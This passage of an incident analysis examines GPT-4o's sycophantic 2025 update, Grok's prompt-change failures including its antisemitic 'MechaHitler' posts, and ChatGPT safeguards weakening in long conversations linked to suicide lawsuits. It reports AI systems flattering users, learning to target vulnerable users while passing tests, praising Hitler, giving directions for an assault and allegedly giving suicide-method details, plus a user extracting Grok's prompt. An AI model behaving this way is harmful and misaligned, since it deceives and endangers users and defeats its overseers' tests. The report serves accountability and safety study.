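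An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes a frank reply and a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank reply 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. Engineers then add a user-feedback signal, weighted at 20%, that scores the frank reply 0.30 and the flattering one 0.90. Separately, they try fresher training data, which puts more correct facts into the flattering reply and raises its primary score to 0.70.

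| Version of the training | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
| With user feedback | 0.70 | 0.66 | Frank |
| With fresher data | 0.80 | 0.70 | Frank |
| With both | 0.70 | 0.74 | Flattering |

Engineers who tested the fresher data and the second reward separately would see the frank reply win every time, but combining the two changes makes the flattering reply win.

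Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams examined what went into the update and found that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In the example, giving user feedback 30% of the weight would make the flattering reply win by 0.69 to 0.65, without any other change. If something like this happened, a separate test of the feedback signal could have revealed the problem. OpenAI called its own explanation an early assessment. It could check that explanation by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but nobody outside the company can.

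Later research makes both user feedback and memory plausible causes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between replies. In the first, where paid workers acted as users, the chosen reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where ordinary users vote, and only 1.5 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values.

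People often preferred agreement where it was appropriate, so these averages don't show a general preference for flattery. But when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while people in the diverse-values dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one. ChatGPT's ratings come from ordinary users, as Chatbot Arena's votes do, so they may resemble those votes more than the judgements of paid workers.

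OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

### What OpenAI's checks found

Engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. Results on the scored behaviour tests were also generally good. But the release tests focused mostly on malicious users, and a sycophantic model harms well-intentioned ones.

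A version known internally as HH performed best in the A/B test. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI by then, so the test also rewarded something the company wanted for commercial reasons. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have confirmed more precisely that people liked the model.

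Only the "vibe check" by experienced staff raised doubts. OpenAI wrote that some of these testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. It also wrote that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that testers had not explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, because some were more concerned about tone and style.

The Times account differs on this point. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. The article places these events before the release but does not give a date for the channel's creation.

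Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but left the word out of its test results. OpenAI's version would still make a specific warning sound like vague unease, and the company had a reason to present it that way. But the employees spoke months after they knew the outcome, so hindsight bias may have affected their memories.

The Slack messages would settle the question. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and other subjects.

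OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the release process. The Times reports that staff were already working on sycophancy tests. Without such a test, managers had to weigh good test scores and a favourable A/B test against the impressions of a few testers, and they released the model. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' impressions.

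OpenAI has not published how often its testers had called earlier models slightly off, or how often they had been right, so it is hard to judge how much weight the managers should have given this warning.

The speed of the release is easier to criticise. OpenAI did not recognise the problem until Sunday, and by then everyone had the update. If only 5% of users had received it that weekend, it would have reached about 25 million weekly users instead of 500 million, and that would still have been more than enough to produce complaints.

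### What was known by April 2025

Researchers had described sycophancy years earlier. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested models with multiple-choice questions in which the user first introduced themselves as holding a view on, for example, politics or philosophy. The models tended to choose the answer that matched that view.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, then tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four more realistic tasks:

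- When users asked for feedback on an argument, poem or solution, the assistants praised it more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- When a user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. OpenAI's GPT-4 resisted best.
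- When a user named the wrong author of a famous poem, the assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could identify the real author if asked.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared. They labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and calculated how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, though people also favoured truthful replies. The scoring model used to train Claude 2 had learned similar preferences. It scored a persuasive reply that confirmed a user's misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

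Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) described small models trained on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback that OpenAI was about to add. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The models initially behaved safely but learned to encourage such users within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users and target them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

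These experiments were more extreme than OpenAI's training, because ratings were the main or only reward and programs simulated the users. They don't show how much flattery a large model would produce if user feedback were a smaller part of its reward. But they described the mechanism in a form that an engineer could test.

OpenAI had also prohibited sycophancy. In the Model Spec of 12 February 2025, ten weeks before the update, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that breaks the traditional syllable pattern, and OpenAI labelled a reply that only praises the poem a violation. An engineer could have turned such examples into a release test with almost no changes.

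### Whether a test would have stopped the release

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy with little effort. Sharma and colleagues had published their questions and code, which already worked on OpenAI's models, and the Times reports that Anthropic had developed its own test in 2022. It is less certain that such a test would have caught the April update. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have had a test but asks what it would have shown.

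Williams and colleagues ran two of Sharma and colleagues' tests on models they had trained themselves, and the scores often did not change even though the models had become harmful. When only 2% of users rewarded bad replies, the scores were no different from the original model's. General test questions do not resemble a conversation with a vulnerable user, so they may never trigger the harmful behaviour.

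The April update was easier to catch because its flattery was widespread. Many users noticed it within days, in ordinary conversations about business ideas and personal plans. Asking the old and new versions a few hundred such questions would probably have shown a difference. OpenAI would have needed questions about advice and feedback as well as factual ones, but its Model Spec already contained examples of both.

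Even with a sycophancy test, managers might have released the update despite a bad score, just as they overruled the testers. But they had discounted the testers' doubts as subjective, and a measured rise in sycophancy would have been harder to dismiss. After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them perfectly.

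### How far training has reduced sycophancy

Sycophancy has fallen a lot since developers began training against it directly. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. The version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with free users and 75% less common with paying users.

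OpenAI made these measurements itself, and a model trained to do well on a score may partly learn what the scoring program overlooks. The results on real conversations ease this concern, but only if a different program or a person graded them. Even if those results are accurate, between a quarter and a third of the sycophantic replies remain.

Other developers have the same problem. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Claude models were also regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed users' delusions, according to Techzine (2025). Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. A program found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for questions about relationships and 38% for questions about spirituality. It was 18% in conversations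 where the user pushed back and 9% where they did not.

Anthropic then trained new models on invented conversations in which users discuss relationships and push back. It tested them on the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic cautions that many things change between models, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from this training. Anthropic's percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's scores because the two companies define and grade sycophancy differently.

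Reducing sycophancy can also have side effects. A model that never gives in to a user will also reject good corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training should preserve a model's ability to change its answer for good reasons. Friendliness is also hard to separate from flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competitive pressure had never been greater. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

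### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI described the version it restored, known internally as GG, as more balanced. But Sam Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and those would include GG. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default model until August, and some users in distress kept talking to it.

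Restoring GG was a separate decision, and OpenAI knew about the problem by then. As a precaution, the company adjusted the system prompt, though it notes that this has less effect than changing the post-training. Restoring a version older than GG might have helped more, but OpenAI has not published sycophancy scores for those versions.

### Classification

The failure was foreseeable and probably preventable, but it was not deliberate. OpenAI wanted people to like ChatGPT and return to it, and flattery could serve that goal. However, OpenAI's own rules prohibited flattery, and it withdrew the update within days.

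The missing release test was a **skipped practice**. The evidence is strong, because published research and the Model Spec described the failure before the release, usable tests existed, and OpenAI admitted that its release process included none. The evidence that a test would have stopped the update is only moderate. The root cause is the rule that led to this omission, under which a fault in the model's behaviour towards ordinary users could not block a release. Changing that rule would prevent similar incidents, including ones unrelated to flattery. Overruling the testers and releasing the update to everyone within a day were contributing factors.

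The interaction between the changes was arguably an unknown failure mode, since nobody had described what the combination would do. The evidence for this is weak, because it depends on OpenAI's early assessment and the Times reported a simpler cause that researchers had already described. Either way, OpenAI did not need to understand the interaction to notice that the finished model flattered people.

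Sycophancy itself was a known but unsolved problem, and it remains partly unsolved. The evidence for this is strong, since several developers have trained against it and still measure it in their models. The large reduction in GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI could have done more before April 2025, but its engineers may not have known in April how well the method that worked in August would work.

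## Changes to instructions without adequate review: Grok in 2025

OpenAI's testers tried the sycophantic update before its release, but at Musk's company xAI, one of the changes that made its chatbot Grok misbehave in 2025 bypassed review. Grok has its own app, but its most visible form is an account that replies publicly to anyone who tags it on X, Musk's social network. A single line added to that account's system prompt can therefore cause a public incident within hours.

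### February: an instruction to protect Musk and Trump

About a week after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a user asked it who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print its instructions. eWeek reported that one of the instructions was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025), Babuschkin says that Musk was not involved and that the employee made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He also said that code reviewers had missed the change. The last two statements can both be true if xAI had a review process that did not require explicit approval.

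xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should", since users could read the prompt, but this left them to find the fault after release. Babuschkin's reported comments promise no new safeguard.

### May: "white genocide" in unrelated conversations

On 14 May Grok began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about the New York Knicks roster. It seemed normal the next day. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from deeplearning.ai, notes that X users were again the first to spot the problem and that xAI did not name the person responsible.

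This time, according to IT-Online, xAI promised three fixes. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. The company admitted that the employee had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. xAI therefore already knew that prompt changes needed review, but its software did not prevent employees from skipping that review.

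### July: antisemitic posts

In June Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it wrote that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) used the published logs to show that on 6 July xAI added an instruction that Grok should not "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and told users how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a lawyer in Minnesota, and assault him.

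xAI blamed a different change. According to its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July added a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired. The update was active for 16 hours. xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions and identified three harmful lines. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, xAI said, they led Grok to repeat and reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

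The fixes from May did not prevent this. xAI had published its prompt, but the retired lines came from other code, so readers of the published prompt could not have seen them. The new checks covered edits to the prompt and may not have applied to a code update that changed it indirectly. xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, but it did not switch the account off until 3:13 p.m. Its first public statement, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), thanked X's users for helping it identify problems quickly.

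xAI then deleted the retired code, reorganised the system, and said it had added monitoring and checks before release. Outsiders could not easily verify this. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, that same week without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. On 21 July Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, asked which of the checks promised in May the company had actually introduced. The signatories were members of Congress from both parties.

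### What change control would have required

Software engineers have long used change control, a set of rules on who may alter a running system. Usually, a second person must approve each change, and the software blocks any change without that approval. Engineers test the change, then release it to a small share of users. Staff are alerted automatically if something goes wrong, and they can restore the previous version with one command.

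| Step | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer | Reviewers missed the change | An employee bypassed review | Not disclosed |
| Test before release | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | xAI says it tests changes, but the update got through |
| Gradual rollout | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Alarm | Users found the fault | Users found the fault | xAI's staff noticed the next morning, and users complained |
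| Rollback | Soon after users complained | By the next day | xAI switched the account off after 16 hours |

The May fault affected ordinary questions, so a test would almost certainly have caught it. If one reply in ten brought up South Africa, a test of 50 everyday questions would have had only a 0.5% chance of missing the fault. The July fault was harder to find because it depended partly on what other users had written. If one reply in 500 praised Hitler, a test of 50 questions would have had about a 90% chance of missing the fault, and xAI would have needed about 2,000 questions to bring that chance below 2%.

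xAI had a cheaper option in July. A short program could have compared the full text that reached the model with the text that staff had approved, and blocked the update if they differed. This does not require anyone to predict how a model will respond.

Recent guidance for developers applies the same rules to prompts. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends treating every prompt change as a code change with its own evaluation, and never changing the model and the prompt at the same time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that edits made to fix one complaint can damage something else, and advises running the full set of tests each time. Both appeared after the Grok incidents, so they do not show what xAI should have known in 2025. xAI's own review process for prompts, which existed by May of that year, is better evidence of that.

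### Competing accounts of July

xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Musk's explanations varied. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and PC Gamer quotes another post that blamed "a system prompt regression". Both fit xAI's account. On 12 July, however, Musk described spending several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, and wrote that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative reproduces the post, in which the problem is how to avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler.

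These accounts are compatible if the instructions triggered the behaviour and the model's training had made it possible. Removing the instructions could then stop the posts, even though a better-trained model might not have praised Hitler when given the same instructions. The change on 7 July would be "independent of the underlying language model", but the model's training would still have contributed to the result.

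The timing is a bigger problem for xAI's explanation. Grok had already told a user that "Jewish executives" dominated the Hollywood studios and influenced their content with themes that some people saw as subversive. *Did You Try ‘Improved’ Grok?* (Amin, 2025) reported such answers at 8:26 a.m. Indian time on 7 July, about 27 hours before the update that xAI blamed, so the update cannot have caused them. They were milder than the posts of 8 July, so the retired instructions may have worsened a problem that xAI's earlier changes had started.

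Several earlier changes are possible causes. On the night of 8 July, xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims, which suggests it suspected that line at first. In *No, Grok, No*, thezvi doubted that this line alone could have such an effect, and quoted an observer who had noticed a much larger edit two days earlier. That edit had removed instructions to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. The same observer thought Musk's posts implied that xAI had also been retraining the model.

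In all the reports thezvi had seen, the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public account did not, which supports xAI's explanation. If both ran on the same model, the difference must have come from the instructions or the surrounding software. xAI could test the competing explanations by giving the July model each version of the prompt, with and without the retired lines, and publishing how often it produced antisemitic replies.

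### How far a small change can spread

Research on training supports the idea that a narrow change can have broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a well-known experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o extra training on only insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was already publicly known when Grok failed in July, and thezvi suggested it as a possible cause.

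Researchers disagree about how predictable the effect is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal activity to measure each test question's distance from the training data. After training, answers to closer questions tended to be more harmful. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. But adding a few random characters or word fragments to a question could shift the harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100, and distance did not reliably predict those shifts. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle and highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data.

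If xAI changed only the instructions in July, these results are an imperfect guide. The relationship with distance largely disappeared when Li and colleagues used instructions, rather than retraining, to make models act evil.

In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) tested an AI agent that rates, from 1 to 5, how well a candidate fits a job. They added an irrelevant category to a different part of the agent's instructions, and the average score over 12 job descriptions rose by 0.17 points. No recommendation changed, so a test that checked only the final decisions would have missed the effect. Adding 200 lines about evaluating recipes had no detectable effect, so the length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. The experiment covered one agent and one model, and the shift was tiny compared with Grok's.

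Developers therefore cannot reliably predict an edit's effect by reading it, so testing matters more. The tests also need to cover many kinds of behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways, which a single safety score would hide. Outsiders can do some of this testing. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a method of detecting ideological shifts and tries it on a version of Grok 4's published prompt rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggested that the method also works on long, real prompts.

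### How much of this xAI wanted

xAI wanted Grok to be less "woke" and more willing to offend. The New York Times tested this by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. As The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports, by 11 July the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Some changes directly followed Musk's complaints. A version for businesses, without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

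xAI also restored its permission to make politically incorrect claims on 15 July, a week after removing it. By then the company had seen the worst that could happen while that line was in the prompt. It may have restored the line because its experiments had blamed others, which would make the decision less reckless, but it plainly wanted the behaviour that the line encouraged.

The instruction to match the tone of posts is a less clear case. Somebody at xAI chose it, presumably to make replies more engaging. The risk was obvious on a network where many posts are hateful, and Microsoft's Tay had failed on the same network in 2016. But xAI had retired the instruction, and its return in July was apparently an accident. xAI deleted the posts praising Hitler and apologised, and nothing suggests that it wanted them. It wanted a chatbot that would offend some people, but it had no reliable way to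 control whom the chatbot offended or how.

### A contrast: the sexualised images of 2026

Around January 2026, users used Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexual positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

This was foreseeable without new research. Six months earlier, Saeedy had said that AI developers already installed safeguards against child pornography. In its risk reports to the European Union, X called such material a "highly adversarial area", yet rated its spread as low risk and never assessed Grok. Vergnolle also cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. xAI could have blocked sexual edits to photographs of real people while keeping most of the image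 tool's usefulness. In January, X focused its response on users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences.

Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June 2026 that the deepfakes broke the country's privacy law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). That finding does not show which safeguards xAI considered and rejected. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available that month. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January 2026 that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue, and it was still issuing updates in October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission's investigation remained open in early December.

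### Classification

The February and May incidents were both foreseeable and preventable, and in both the **skipped practice** was a review that nobody could bypass. The evidence for this is moderate. xAI admitted that its review failed, and by May it had the February incident as a warning. But the only evidence that nobody senior approved the changes is the company's own statement. If somebody senior did approve them, they were deliberate choices.

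The root cause of the July incident was a release process that let untested text reach the public account, which was a **skipped practice**. The evidence for this is moderate because xAI has not explained how the update passed its tests. Grok's political slant and permission to offend were probably a contributing factor. They were a **deliberate choice**, and the evidence for this is strong because the published prompts are dated and xAI restored the permission after the incident. The antisemitism itself was not deliberate. Making a chatbot provocative without occasional extremism was a **known but unsolved problem**, though the evidence for this is weak because xAI may simply have trained its model badly.

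Moderate evidence suggests that the failure to block sexualised images of real people was a **skipped practice**. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed safeguards or left them out for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If internal records confirm that, the permissive design was also a deliberate choice.

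## Safeguards that weaken in long conversations: the suicide-linked cases

Grok's faults became public within hours, but a chatbot can also behave well at first and fail after months of conversation with one person. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules.

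OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. The date matters because if staff knew before April 2025, they knowingly left the system unchanged.

### Why a long conversation might weaken the safeguards

Long conversations would produce more failures even if the model never changed its behaviour. Suppose a chatbot answers safely 99.5% of the time, whatever came before. Over 300 replies to a person in crisis, the chance that all of them are safe is only 22%. Drift is a further problem, in which the failure rate of each reply rises as the conversation goes on. OpenAI did not explain what causes it, but there are at least four plausible mechanisms:

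- Post-training may consist mostly of short exchanges, so the model gets little practice at refusing a request in the 200th message.
- The model bases each reply on all the text before it. A system prompt of 1,000 words is half of a 2,000-word text but 1% of a 100,000-word one, so the conversation may come to outweigh the instructions.
- The model may imitate the user's tone. After hours of hopeless messages, a hopeless reply is a likely continuation. Microsoft suspected something similar when Bing Chat turned hostile in 2023.
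- Memory may carry personal details from one chat to the next without the warning signs, so that a dangerous request looks harmless.

The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile makes models agree too readily, which suggests that memory can do harm, but they measured agreement rather than safety. OpenAI later got safer replies by passing warning signs from one chat to the next, which supports the last explanation. Microsoft suspected that imitation of tone played a part but published no test of this.

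An experiment could separate the effects of length and content by asking a model the same dangerous question at the start of a chat, after 200 messages about cooking, and after 200 messages of despair with sympathetic replies. If the safeguards weakened after the cooking messages, length alone would be enough to weaken them. If they weakened only after the despairing messages, content would matter more. OpenAI's published results do not separate the two effects.

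### Single questions and long conversations

Much of the early testing missed the problem because it used single questions. In a study that Fortune (2025) covered the day the Raines sued, McBain and colleagues worked with psychiatrists and clinical psychologists to write 30 questions about suicide and rate their risk. Three chatbots regularly refused the six riskiest questions, but their answers to slightly more indirect ones varied. The researchers did not test multi-turn conversations, so the reassuring refusals come from short exchanges, where OpenAI says its safeguards work best.

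In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC compare two of OpenAI's own results for GPT-4o. The model scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts, but 73.5% on a newer test with several rounds of conversation. The lawyers conclude that the older tests created an illusion of safety. However, OpenAI also designed the newer test to be more challenging, so conversation length may explain only part of the drop.

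OpenAI built a more direct test in autumn 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a set of long conversations, based on real situations, that staff selected because models were likely to fail on them. The company estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable, and reported that the safety of the October version of GPT-5 held up better as conversations grew longer.

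In 2026, before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user holds an extended conversation with the model about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. A simulated user can react to what the new model writes, whereas a fixed transcript contains replies that an earlier model or a person wrote. If drift builds up through the model's own replies, a test that uses a fixed transcript may miss it.

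### The Raine case

The family's lawyers allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. By March 2025 he was using it for an average of 3.7 hours a day. They allege that it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress and offered to draft a farewell note.

The lawyers' most important allegation for tracing the cause is that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm but never stopped a conversation. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The systems flagged 181 of these messages with more than 50% confidence, and even an alarm that responded only to scores above 90% would have gone off 23 times. The same tool also missed a very grave message, scoring the last photograph Adam uploaded at 0%.

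It is uncertain whether OpenAI produced these flags at the time. Tech Policy Press found the same counts in the original complaint, which the lawyers filed before OpenAI would normally have had to hand over internal records. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside programmers, so the lawyers could have run the chats through it. If they did, the figures would show that the tool could have detected the crisis, but not that OpenAI had detected it.

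OpenAI has confirmed that the programs that screened ChatGPT's replies sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. If its systems detected a user planning to harm somebody else, a small team reviewed the conversation and could contact the police. OpenAI described no such review for users in danger of harming themselves, and wrote that it did not refer those cases to the police, to respect the users' privacy.

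OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in its court answer, the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before using it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

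More than 100 referrals do not rule out harmful replies. In August, OpenAI itself described how a chatbot can recommend a hotline and later break its rules. The argument about earlier risk factors is stronger, because nobody can establish what would have happened to Adam without the chatbot. The failure of the safeguards may have contributed to his death without being its main cause.

In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also blamed misuse, including "unforeseeable use". It pointed out that its terms prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. This is a poor argument that the use was unforeseeable, because OpenAI had written rules for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users and so expected some users to be suicidal.

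### The dispute over OpenAI's rules

The family's lawyers call drift a distraction and write that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. In their view, the real cause was a change in OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse self-harm content. The first Model Spec, of 8 May 2024, required it to let users feel heard, to offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

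The documents partly support this claim. OpenAI did choose to keep the chatbot talking to people in distress, and a model with that instruction will have longer conversations about suicide, in which drift has more time to develop. But the lawyers overstate the earlier rule when they say it barred any discussion of suicide. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which does not obviously cover a user who says they feel suicidal. The 2025 rules still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm, so the worst replies in the complaint would have broken both versions.

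The two explanations make different predictions. If the rules were the main cause, dangerous replies should have become more common soon after each change, in short chats as well as long ones. OpenAI could check this in its logs, if it still has them.

### The testing of GPT-4o in 2024

According to the complaint, Altman learned in the spring of 2024 that Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May, and moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May. The lawyers cite press reports that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and they allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. They quote an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process," and OpenAI's preparedness team as calling the testing "squeezed". The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, repeated the charge to TIME, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's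 request for comment.

A rushed schedule would be a serious failing, but it explains less about this incident than the lawyers suggest. The preparedness team evaluates catastrophic risks, so with extra weeks it probably still would not have tested long conversations with a lonely teenager. If the self-harm tests used only single prompts, more time might only have added more single prompts. OpenAI also had almost 11 months between the launch and Adam's death to add a test of longer conversations. The compressed schedule may have contributed to this failure, but the public evidence that it did is weak.

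### The other lawsuits

In an earlier, similar case, a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died in 2024. The company argued that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge let the case proceed, saying she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output is speech. The ruling decided which claims could proceed, so it does not establish what the company knew. Character.AI sells long emotional conversations with invented characters, so a strict turn limit would reduce its product's usefulness much more than it reduced a search engine's.

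California's courts have combined many of the suits against OpenAI into one proceeding in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the motion behind the first group. Five of the eight cases it discusses concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also lists Microsoft as a defendant.

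By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A main dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter law on defective products.

One of the newest cases involves a much later version of ChatGPT. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father says that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The suit alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he spoke of suicide. This is only one side's account, but if it is correct, OpenAI can't argue that it did not yet know of the problem,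 because it had publicly admitted it eight months before Mathias died.

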